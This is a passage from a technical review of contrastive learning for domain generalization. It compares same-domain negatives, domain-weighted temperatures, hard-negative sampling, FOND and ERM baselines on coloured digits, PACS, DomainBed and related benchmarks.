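Here $\tau_\alpha$ is the baseline temperature, which also applies to the positive, $\tau_\beta$ controls how strongly the domain matters, $N_D$ is the number of domains, and $\tau_{\min}$ is a floor. One version, domain-weighted negatives, takes the anchor's domain as known and estimates only the negative's. The other, domain-weighted pairs, estimates both. The domain classifier's loss doesn't affect the encoder, so the encoder isn't trained to recognise the domain or to hide it.

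For example, suppose the anchor is red, with $\tau_\alpha = 0.125$ and $\tau_\beta = 0.1$. A negative that is red with probability 0.9 gets a temperature of 0.085, and one that is red with probability 0.1 gets 0.165. The table shows how much each negative adds to the denominator of the loss at three invented levels of similarity to the anchor.

| Similarity to the anchor | Probably red | Probably blue | Ratio |
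|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 359 | 20.7 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 39,666 | 234 | 170 |

A negative's domain has a large effect when the negative is hard and almost none when it is easy. Lewis and colleagues argue that weights outside the exponential would have a negligible effect by comparison. That seems too strong, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would create a ninefold difference at every level of similarity.

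For domain-weighted pairs, the researchers chose a $\tau_\alpha$ of 0.175 and a $\tau_\beta$ of 1. With these values, the formula falls below zero once $w_{ij}$ exceeds 0.675, so besides preventing numerical errors, the floor sets the temperature for every negative that clearly comes from the anchor's domain.

The next table compares both versions with other ways to remove domain information. One method penalises differences between the red and blue embeddings by adding maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ, to the loss. Another trains the encoder against an adversarial domain classifier. The method in the last row adds random colour changes to pooled contrast. Lewis and colleagues treat it as an upper limit because it requires knowing in advance how the domains differ.

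| Training | Green digits | Red and blue digits | Domain probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled contrast | 78.4% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| Same-domain negatives | 72.8% | 89.6% | 49.6% |
| MMD penalty | 68.8% | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Adversarial domain classifier | 70.0% | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Domain-weighted negatives | 80.7% | 92.9% | 53.0% |
| Domain-weighted pairs | 81.9% | 94.5% | 52.0% |
| Random colour changes | 97.8% | 97.6% | 49.0% |

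All six alternatives to pooled contrast reduced domain information, but three of them lowered accuracy on green digits. Same-domain negatives and random colour changes gave almost the same probe score, but their accuracy on green digits differed by 25 points. Lewis and colleagues suggest that their method does better than the strict restriction because the encoder can still learn from negatives of the other colour.

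### More labels reverse the result

The disadvantage of same-domain negatives disappeared when the classifier had more labels. This table gives accuracy on green digits.

| Training | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled contrast | 78.4% | 77.4% | 71.6% |
| Same-domain negatives | 72.8% | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| MMD penalty | 68.8% | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial domain classifier | 70.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
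| Domain-weighted negatives | 80.7% | 89.9% | 90.8% |
| Domain-weighted pairs | 81.9% | 90.3% | 87.1% |

With all the labels, same-domain negatives beat pooled contrast by 17 points. Domain-weighted negatives beat it by 19.2 points and domain-weighted pairs by 15.5. Pooled contrast got worse on green as labels increased, although it improved on red and blue. This may be because, if the embeddings contain colour, a classifier trained on thousands of labels can learn rules that work only for the training colours. With 69 labels, the classifier may be too crude to learn such rules, so removing colour helps less. The result with 1% of the labels is therefore weak evidence that same-domain negatives harm generalization, but it shows that a low probe score doesn't guarantee a gain.

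### Why a probe at chance can mislead

The domain probe only tests whether red and blue digits have different embeddings. An encoder that adds together the red and blue colour channels would give a pure red digit and a pure blue digit the same embedding, and the probe would score at chance. But a pure green digit has nothing in either channel, so the encoder couldn't distinguish it from the black background. The encoder would be useless on the new domain despite being invariant across the training domains. Unlike the separate rotations described earlier, this problem can occur even when the training domains line up exactly.

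An appendix to the paper contains a close match to this case. Lewis and colleagues varied the spread of colours within each domain and tested a version of domain-weighted negatives in which they retrained the domain classifier on every batch. In all five experiments with that version, the probe found almost no domain information.

| Standard deviation of colour | Green digits | Red and blue digits | Domain probe |
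|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 97.4% | 50.2% |
| 25 | 76.9% | 95.6% | 50.9% |
| 50 | 77.5% | 93.1% | 50.0% |
| 75 | 91.3% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| 150 | 92.8% | 93.2% | 50.6% |

When every training digit was exactly pure red or pure blue, the encoder lost the distinction between the two colors but still did no better than guessing on green. As the spread of colors increased, accuracy on green doubled while the probe score stayed the same. Loss of domain information can't account for this improvement, because the encoder had already lost that information before the spread increased. The extra variety probably explains it, since a wide spread puts some green into the training digits and the domains start to overlap.

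In Tsai, Li and colleagues' experiment with coloured backgrounds, removing more colour information also did not always improve accuracy. Finer colour groups generally removed more of it, but digit accuracy declined beyond ten groups.

### How the researchers chose the settings

Lewis and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on purple digits with 1% of the labels. Purple is a mixture of red and blue, so accuracy on purple may not predict accuracy on green well. Two settings of domain-weighted pairs had almost equal accuracy on purple (91.7% and 91.4%) but very different accuracy on green (63.8% and 88.1%). For both domain-weighted methods, the best setting reached about 88% on green, while the selected settings reached 80.7% and 81.9%.

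The problem affected every method that tries to remove domain differences, including same-domain negatives, but affected pooled contrast relatively little. So the 5.6-point deficit of same-domain negatives might come partly from choosing the wrong temperature. The domain-weighted, MMD and adversarial methods also had more chances to do well, with 40 combinations of settings each, compared with 10 temperatures each for pooled contrast and same-domain negatives.

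These results come from one small artificial task with two classes and one feature that changes, and the main table gives no measure of variation between runs. Lewis and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. They also left out the small extra network that SimCLR places before the loss, because adding one to pooled contrast lowered accuracy on both old and new colours. They suspect that the extra network learns to ignore the domain instead of the encoder doing so, and that discarding it after training loses the benefit. They add that this may not hold for real data. Gains or losses of a few points here do not predict what would happen with hospital scans or PACS. The experiment is more useful as a counterexample to the idea that invariance between training domains is enough.

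### Are harder negatives enough?

If the loss of domain information doesn't explain the gains in other experiments, harder negatives might. Same-domain negatives are harder than negatives pooled across domains for any encoder that can detect the domain, and harder negatives can help even when the data isn't divided into domains.

*Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Wu, Mosse and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ordinary image collections. Its method, Ring, ranks the stored embeddings by similarity to the anchor and draws negatives only from between two percentiles. The lower limit excludes easy negatives, and the upper limit excludes the most similar images, which may show the same thing as the anchor. The lower limit rises during training, so the negatives become harder.

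They added Ring to three contrastive methods and tested each on four datasets. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.2 points in 11 of the 12 cases and stayed the same in the other. With MoCo, it rose from 83.1% to 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 54.6% on ImageNet. Encoders trained with Ring on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on other datasets when a new classifier was fitted to each. With MoCo, the gain was 4.6 points on flowers and 2.0 on traffic signs, but only 0.1 on aircraft. In domain generalization experiments with domain labels, it would have been easy to credit these improvements to invariance.

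The gradual increase in difficulty mattered. On CIFAR-10, a method with a memory bank reached 81.2% with ordinary negatives and 83.9% with Ring, but only 81.4% when the negatives were hard from the start. Same-domain contrast usually applies its restriction from the first step, and Lewis and colleagues' method does the reverse of Ring, emphasizing same-domain negatives most while the encoder can still detect the domain. If difficulty alone explained the benefit, this would be a poor schedule.

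Wu and colleagues interpret same-speaker negatives in speech as harder negatives. Tsai, Li and colleagues raised accuracy from 89.9% to 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.8% to 81.2% on ImageNet-100 by giving more weight to negatives with similar embeddings. These gains are as large as many from same-domain negatives.

Difficulty can also change which features an encoder learns. Robinson and colleagues found that harder negatives improved shape and texture at the expense of colour, using a sampler from Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. To avoid this trade-off, the 2021 paper proposes implicit feature modification. It makes each positive less similar to the anchor by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ and each negative more similar by the same amount, then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. The altered loss is

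$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s(a,p)-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s(a,p)-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{(s(a,n_k)+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{-\varepsilon/\tau}$ shows that this is ordinary InfoNCE with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times, which is about 2.7 times when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.2. Making all negatives harder by the same amount is therefore equivalent to adding copies of each one.

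This change improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On lung scans from a multi-centre study, it raised the share of variation in a lung function measure that a linear model could explain from 0.566 to 0.615. The method used no centre labels. Greater difficulty can therefore produce a gain on a multi-centre dataset even when the negatives still come from every centre.

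Some results suggest that the difficulty of the negatives doesn't fully explain the gain. In the DARLING experiments, adversarial negatives made almost no difference when pooled across domains, but a similar method with same-domain negatives gained 5.9 points. In Lewis and colleagues' experiment, pooled contrast could also use low temperatures, which emphasise hard negatives, but the selected version still performed worse than the domain-weighted ones.

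*Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (Merrick, 2024) increased the difficulty of the negatives while keeping their source and number fixed. Merrick trained a text-embedding model on about half a million pairs of web-search queries and passages, all from the MSMARCO dataset. He used an existing model to divide the pairs into ten topics and drew each batch from a single topic. The training loss was much higher than with random batches, so the negatives were harder.

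Grouping by passage raised the search score on MSMARCO itself from 32.86 to 33.58. The score measures how well the first ten results are ranked, and 100 is perfect. The average over 15 search benchmarks rose only from 39.23 to 39.50, and the score on SciFact, which covers scientific claims, fell by nearly 2 points. Harder negatives alone therefore helped little here. But topic is part of a text's content, so single-topic batches may also have removed some of the reward for learning useful distinctions.

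### Does the number of negatives matter?

When two colours are equally common, masking out negatives of the other colour halves the number of negatives, which could hide a benefit of restricting them to the anchor's domain. Single-domain batches could exaggerate the benefit, because they supply many more negatives from that domain.

Removing easy negatives seems to do little harm. Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, ranked the negatives in MoCo V2 by similarity to each anchor. Training on only the hardest 5% gave ImageNet accuracy within 0.7 points of training on all of them. Accuracy was about 15 points lower than with the full set when training used only the next hardest 5%, and about 5 points lower when it used only the easiest 95%. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) also found that most of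 the negatives in a long queue contribute little.

When an encoder relies on style, many negatives from other domains are easy, so masking out those domains loses little. Once the encoder ignores the domain, negatives from other domains are as hard as the rest, and the mask discards useful ones too. This supports Lewis and colleagues' explanation of why gradual weighting did better than the strict restriction. Running pooled contrast with half as many negatives would have tested that explanation.

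In text search, the source of the negatives seems to matter more than their number. Merrick reproduces an earlier comparison from the developers of Arctic Embed, a family of text-embedding models. Single-source batches of about 4,000 pairs beat mixed batches of about 16,000 on a benchmark of scientific papers, and single-source batches of 16,000 did best.

That result rules out the total number of negatives as the reason for the gain, but not the number of useful ones. With ten equally large sources, a mixed batch of 16,000 would contain only about 1,600 pairs from the query's own source. The single-source batch had more than twice as many, and those pairs were probably among the hardest negatives, so source, difficulty and effective number all changed together.

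### An experiment that separates the explanations

To separate them, an experiment would need to vary the domain of the negatives while keeping their difficulty and number fixed. The artificial encoder from the worked example shows what could still differ. If it gives equal shares to content and style, an elephant photo and a dog sketch both have a similarity of 0.5 to a dog photo. They are equally hard, and the gradient gives them equal weight:

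$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s(a,n_j)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s(a,n_j)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(a,n_k)/\tau}}$$

The right-hand side depends only on similarities. But the encoder must rely less on style to push the elephant photo away, and more on style to push the dog sketch away. If the usual explanation of same-domain contrast is correct, the effect of equally hard negatives should depend on their domain.

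A suitable test could train MoCo on several image styles, with mixed batches and a long queue. For each anchor, the program would

1. sort the stored negatives into narrow bands of similarity, such as 0.40 to 0.45,
2. fill a fixed quota in each band with negatives from the anchor's domain, from other domains, or from both, depending on the version being trained, and
3. apply the same loss, with the same temperature and positives, in every version.

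Mixed batches would keep batch normalisation from favouring any version. The quotas would have to be small enough for both kinds of negatives to fill them, which may be difficult early in training, when few sketches closely resemble a photo. Repeating the test with quotas a quarter of the size would separately measure the effect of the number of negatives.

Among negatives equally similar to the anchor, those from another domain are more likely to share its class, because they differ from it in style and so must match it more closely in content. Cai and colleagues found that same-class negatives can reduce accuracy. At a temperature of 0.07, removing all of them raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.6%. Removing only those among the hardest 0.1% of negatives gave 66.4%, whereas removing the other-class negatives from that group lowered accuracy to 63.7%. The experiment should therefore include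 a run that uses class labels to exclude same-class negatives from every version.

If same-domain negatives gave better accuracy on an unseen style than the same number of equally hard negatives from other domains, difficulty and number couldn't explain the advantage. If both kinds of negatives performed equally well, researchers could use hard negatives and do without domain labels.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Cai and colleagues used the closest method. They varied difficulty and class separately, and replaced the removed negatives with slightly older ones to keep the number fixed. But they used only ImageNet and didn't consider domains.

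Even if same-domain negatives clearly improve accuracy, the loss of domain information may not be the cause, because better content features could produce both. One way to test this is to train an encoder on pooled negatives, remove the directions that a domain probe uses from its embeddings, and fit a new classifier. If accuracy on the unseen style rose to the level of same-domain training, removing the information would be enough to explain the gain. Otherwise, same-domain negatives must also have changed what the encoder learned about content.

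## When does it fail, and when is another method better?

Same-domain negatives fail when a shortcut varies within each domain, and they can discard content when the mix of classes differs between domains. The calculation used earlier for labelled pairs gives the size of both effects. Early in training, the reward for detecting a feature is the rate at which the loss falls as an encoder begins to detect it:

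$$\text{reward} = f - g$$

Here $f$ is the share of positives that match the anchor on the feature, and $g$ is the share of all candidates, both positives and negatives, that match it. Without class labels, the positive is another crop of the anchor's image, so it nearly always matches. With many negatives, the reward is then the share of negatives that differ from the anchor. The numbers in the next four examples are invented.

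### Shortcuts inside a domain

Suppose every photo collection contains equal numbers of cows on grass and camels on sand. Half the negatives for a cow photo show sand, whether they come from one collection or from all of them. The reward for detecting grass is 0.5 in both cases, so restricting the negatives to one collection does not reduce it.

Class labels don't solve the problem. If 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, most positives share the anchor's background, and the reward is 0.32 with or without the restriction.

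The restriction helps if the background differs between collections. For example, if grass appears in 90% of one collection and 10% of another of the same size, the restriction lowers the reward without class labels from 0.5 to 0.18. The reward reaches zero only if each collection has a single background.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list object backgrounds and texture statistics among the spurious correlations that networks commonly learn. To stop rewarding networks for using the background, researchers would have to compare images with the same background. That requires recording the background or inferring it, as Correct-n-Contrast does from a classifier's mistakes. Tsai, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always easy to know which variable to hold constant and that the wrong choice may produce worse embeddings, but they didn't measure how much worse.

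### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of unlabeled scans, and a disease appears in 80% of the scans from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B. If negatives are drawn from both hospitals, half of them differ from the anchor in disease status. If they are drawn only from the anchor's hospital, 32% do on average, so the reward for detecting the disease falls by about a third.

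| Disease rate at A and B | Reward for detecting disease, pooled | Reward for detecting disease, same hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

The reward for detecting the hospital falls from 0.5 to zero in every row. When disease rates differ moderately between hospitals, the restriction therefore removes much more of the incentive to encode the hospital than of the incentive to encode the disease. In the last row, it removes both incentives. Pooled contrast doesn't solve that case either, because an encoder gets the same reward for detecting a scanner's markings as for detecting signs of disease.

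Knowing which hospital a scan came from can also help with diagnosis. If a scan is ambiguous, the best estimate is an 80% chance of disease at A and 20% at B. A classifier for these two hospitals should use that difference, and it can take the hospital's name as a separate input if the embedding lacks it. The old rates may be misleading at a third hospital. Missing disease features are a more serious problem because a separate input can't replace them.

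The heart recordings described earlier, where same-person negatives lowered accuracy, are a real example. Adversarial penalties can do more damage in this situation. Kaai (2024), in *Addressing Data Scarcity in Domain Generalization for Computer Vision Applications*, points out that if a class occurs in only one domain, a domain classifier can identify the domain from that class's features. The penalty then trains the encoder to remove those features, whereas same-domain negatives only stop rewarding them.

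### False negatives in narrow domains

When a domain covers few classes, many of its negatives share the anchor's class. For example, if four domains of equal size each have five classes that appear in no other domain, an anchor in a mixed batch of 1,024 images has 2,046 negatives across all domains. About 102 of these share its class and are therefore false negatives. Masking out the other domains leaves 510 negatives, including all the false ones, because every image removed belongs to another class.

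The false negatives then have a larger effect on training. For an encoder that detects only the class, at a temperature of 0.5, they account for 28% of the total force pushing negatives away in the pooled case and 65% after masking. The encoder can reduce the loss further only by learning what distinguishes one dog from another, such as pose or lighting. A very small domain can be even worse. If it is a single video of one dog, every negative is another frame of that dog.

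Cai and colleagues found a small gain from removing same-class negatives on ImageNet, which suggests that these negatives do modest harm in a varied dataset. They could do more harm in a narrow one. Researchers with class labels can exclude them. Without labels, researchers can merge narrow domains or give negatives from other domains a lower weight instead of deleting them.

### Coarse and wrong domain labels

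Coarse domain labels leave differences in style within a domain. If a dataset has equal numbers of photos, paintings and sketches but labels both paintings and sketches as "art", half the negatives for a sketch are still paintings. Averaged over all anchors, the reward for detecting style is 0.67 with negatives pooled across domains, 0.33 with the coarse labels and zero with a separate label for each style.

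Mistakes in the domain labels have a similar effect. With two equally common domains and a fraction $e$ of labels wrong at random, the remaining reward is $2e(1-e)$. If 10% are wrong, this is 0.18, more than a third of the 0.5 reward under pooled contrast. Such mistakes can matter in practice, since Correct-n-Contrast loses accuracy when its colour labels are noisy.

Finer domain labels aren't always better. Splitting "art" by painter would remove more style from the representations, but it would also create small domains, which have the false-negative problem.

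### Classes found in only one domain

*Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes* (Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla, 2023) studies domain-linked classes, which occur in only one training domain. For example, a factory defect might affect only one product. These classes are difficult because the training data don't show which of their features stay the same when the domain changes. The paper's method, FOND, is designed to learn this from domain-shared classes, which occur in several domains.

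FOND keeps every pair in the supervised contrastive loss but changes the weights:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\alpha_{ip}\,e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

$P(i)$ contains the other examples of the anchor's class. The weight $\alpha_{ip}$ is $a$ if the positive $p$ comes from a different domain than the anchor, and $\beta_{ij}$ is $b$ if example $j$ has a different class but the same domain as the anchor. Both $a$ and $b$ are at least 1, and all other weights are 1.

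Raising $b$ is equivalent to counting each same-domain negative $b$ times. This matters for a domain-linked class because all its positives share the anchor's style, so there are no positives from other domains to help. For example, if a class is found only in photos and the batch has 10 positives, 30 photos of other classes and 80 images from other domains, the reward for detecting style is 0.67 when $b$ is 1, 0.38 when it is 4 and 0.21 when it is 10. Deleting the 80 images from other domains would reduce the reward to zero.

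The weight $a$ has no effect on training in this formula because $\log(a\,e^x) = \log a + x$, and $\log a$ doesn't depend on the embeddings.

FOND also adds a fairness term to the classification and contrastive losses. The term is the absolute difference between the classification losses on domain-linked and domain-shared classes, so it penalizes the model for doing better on one group than the other.

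Kaai and colleagues tested an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on VLCS, PACS and Office-Home. Roughly two thirds or more of the classes are domain-shared in the High setting, and fewer than half are in the Low setting. The table gives accuracy on domain-linked classes in an unseen domain, averaged over three repetitions.

| Training | VLCS, High | PACS, High | Office-Home, High | Average, High | Average, Low |
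|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 51.8% | 13.7% | 37.5% | 34.3% | 41.9% |
| Supervised contrast added (a = b = 1) | 51.3% | 17.3% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 41.0% |
| With weight a | 44.0% | 15.4% | 41.7% | 33.7% | 41.4% |
| With weights a and b | 51.7% | 17.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | 41.5% |
| With both weights and the fairness term | 72.1% | 19.1% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 41.2% |

The 20-point gain on VLCS is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only one VLCS class is domain-linked in the High setting, the gain appears only with the fairness term, and accuracy on the shared classes fell. On PACS, even the full method scores only about 5 points above random guessing among seven classes. In the Low setting, the ordinary classifier had a higher average than every version of FOND.

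Using both weights added 0.8 points over ordinary supervised contrastive learning in the High setting and 0.5 in the Low setting. These gains are too small to credit to the same-domain negatives. If the code follows the formula, the second and third rows of the table differ only through chance and tuning, yet their VLCS results are 7 points apart.

Kaai interprets the results more favourably. On PACS, adding $b$ to the version with $a$ raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points, but the version with neither weight did about as well as the one with both. Kaai also found no apparent benefit from the domain weights on VLCS, where the four photo collections look alike.

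FOND gives more weight to same-domain negatives but keeps negatives from other domains, so it doesn't test using same-domain negatives alone. Its results suggest that this weighting is a poor substitute for training on images of a class from a second domain. Collecting even a few of those images would also give the encoder cross-domain positives.

### What the alternatives require

Other methods avoid some of these problems but need different information.

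| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same-domain negatives | Accurate domain labels and a similar mix of classes in each domain | Leaves shortcuts within domains and doesn't align the domains |
| Augmentation | A known change that a program can imitate | May remove useful features or miss the real change |
| Cross-domain positives | Class labels, or reliable matches between domains | Wrong matches pull different classes together |
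| Adversarial or distribution-matching penalty | Domain labels and careful tuning | May remove class features when class and domain are correlated |

Augmentation is usually the easiest alternative to try. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as feature removal, because the more a program alters a feature, the less a model can rely on that feature. If the alteration matches the real difference between domains, augmentation can work better than any restriction on negatives, as random colour changes did on the coloured digits. Augmentation can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts within a domain, for instance by replacing the backgrounds of cow photos. But no simple alteration imitates a new scanner whose properties nobody has measured.

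Cross-domain positives align examples of the same class, whereas adversarial and MMD penalties align whole distributions. If one hospital has a higher rate of disease than another, forcing embeddings from both hospitals to follow the same distribution makes the embeddings of some diseased scans resemble those of healthy ones.

### Ordinary training is a strong baseline

Before choosing any of these methods, researchers need to know how well ordinary training works. Ordinary training, which this field calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the domains and minimises the average classification loss. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods on DomainBed's seven datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, with 20 random settings per method and test domain, and repeated the study three times.

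No method in the study beat ERM's average by more than one point. On four benchmarks, ERM also beat the best published results the researchers found. They suspect a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and they note that other methods might improve with the same changes. None of the eight methods used contrastive pairs, so the study is a warning about weak baselines rather than a test of same-domain contrast.

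The way researchers choose settings can decide which method scores higher. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for embeddings on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. On DomainBed's coloured digits, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8% when validation data came from the training domains. When the researchers chose settings on the test domain instead, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. In a real application nobody has labelled data from the test domain, so users may be unable to reach the second pair of scores.

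*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) restates the 2020 finding and cites later work that strengthened ERM further through better starting weights and training procedures. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports new results for several of the same methods. The next table compares these results with the 2020 results on the four datasets that both studies used: PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Terra Incognita. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

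| Method | 2020 average | 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| Adversarial domain classifier | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| MMD penalty | 60.4% | 51.1% |

ERM's score is nearly the same in both studies, while the adversarial score differs by 7 points and the MMD score by 9. Differences in tuning probably explain much of this variation. The adversarial and MMD methods may be able to match ERM, but they are easier to tune badly.

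Some newer methods do better than ERM. In the 2026 results, SAGM, which changes how the optimiser searches for good weights, averaged 61.9%. ERM reached the same average with a small vision transformer instead of the ResNet-50, although its accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on data that combine video, sound, text or other signals. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. That conclusion fits their sentiment results, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but understates the gain on motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

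One method, SimMMDG, uses supervised contrastive learning to learn features that different signals share. It beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by 3.9 points on motor faults and by 3.7 on kitchen videos with sound, but scored 1 point lower on sentiment. A specialised method can therefore be worth using for a particular task, but success on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict success on another.

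### Do large pretrained encoders leave room for improvement?

On PACS, large pretrained encoders leave very little room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of several such encoders, leaving out one image style at a time. The largest CLIP model, trained to match web images with their captions, averaged 98.59% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for DomainBed's ResNet-50 in 2020.

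The paper also tested classifiers that receive a description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch". The descriptions did not change average accuracy for the largest CLIP model, but they raised accuracy from 87.63% to 89.04% for the smallest DINOv2 model, which learned from images without captions. Information about the domain can therefore improve accuracy on an unseen style, so removing it is not always the right aim.

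CLIP's high score doesn't show that it can handle unseen styles, because web images include many sketches and cartoons. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by dividing LAION, a very large web image collection, into natural images and renditions such as drawings. CLIP models trained on only one of the two generalised to other domains about as poorly as models trained on ImageNet. Large-scale pretraining thus seems to help mainly because it includes the relevant domains, and much less because of the number of images.

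Fine-tuning can also weaken a pretrained network's links between domains, as *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* found. The benefit of a specialised loss may also depend on whether the encoder stays frozen. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three benchmarks with a frozen encoder. When the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and tested it on the photos in PACS, their method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. They explain that these photos resemble ImageNet, which leaves little to gain, so this result is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on sketches.

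None of these experiments adds same-domain negatives to a large encoder. Doing so is most promising in fields that web images cover poorly or where domain differences persist after large-scale training. Pathology is one such field, since the large encoders described earlier still group tissue images by medical centre.

### Choosing a method

A sensible starting point is a pretrained encoder with ordinary training and strong augmentation, tested on a domain left out of training. If it is almost as accurate there as on familiar domains, same-domain contrastive learning can improve little. Otherwise, the choice of method depends mainly on which labels are available and how the domains differ.

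| Situation | What to try |
|---|---|
| The expected change is known and a program can imitate it | Augmentation, with or without domain labels |
| Class and domain labels, with most classes in several domains | Positives from all domains and negatives from the anchor's domain |
| Class and domain labels, with some classes in only one domain | Images of those classes from a second domain, if possible; otherwise same-domain negatives, with accuracy on those classes measured separately |
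| Domain labels only, with a few large domains and a similar mix of classes | Same-domain negatives, plus a way to link the domains |
| Domain labels only, with very different mixes of classes | Pooled or gently weighted negatives; avoid a strict restriction |
| Many small domains | Merge similar domains or use graded weights |
| No domain labels | Augmentation first; inferred groups only if a labelled sample shows that they don't separate the classes |
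| A shortcut that varies within every domain | Record or infer the shortcut and choose pairs by it, or alter it through augmentation |

With only two or three training domains, leaving one out for validation removes much of the variety that training needs. Researchers can rotate which domain they leave out, then retrain on all of them with the chosen settings. If they expect the new domain to differ in ways that none of the training domains cover, a small labelled sample from it may help more than another training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect and label a few.
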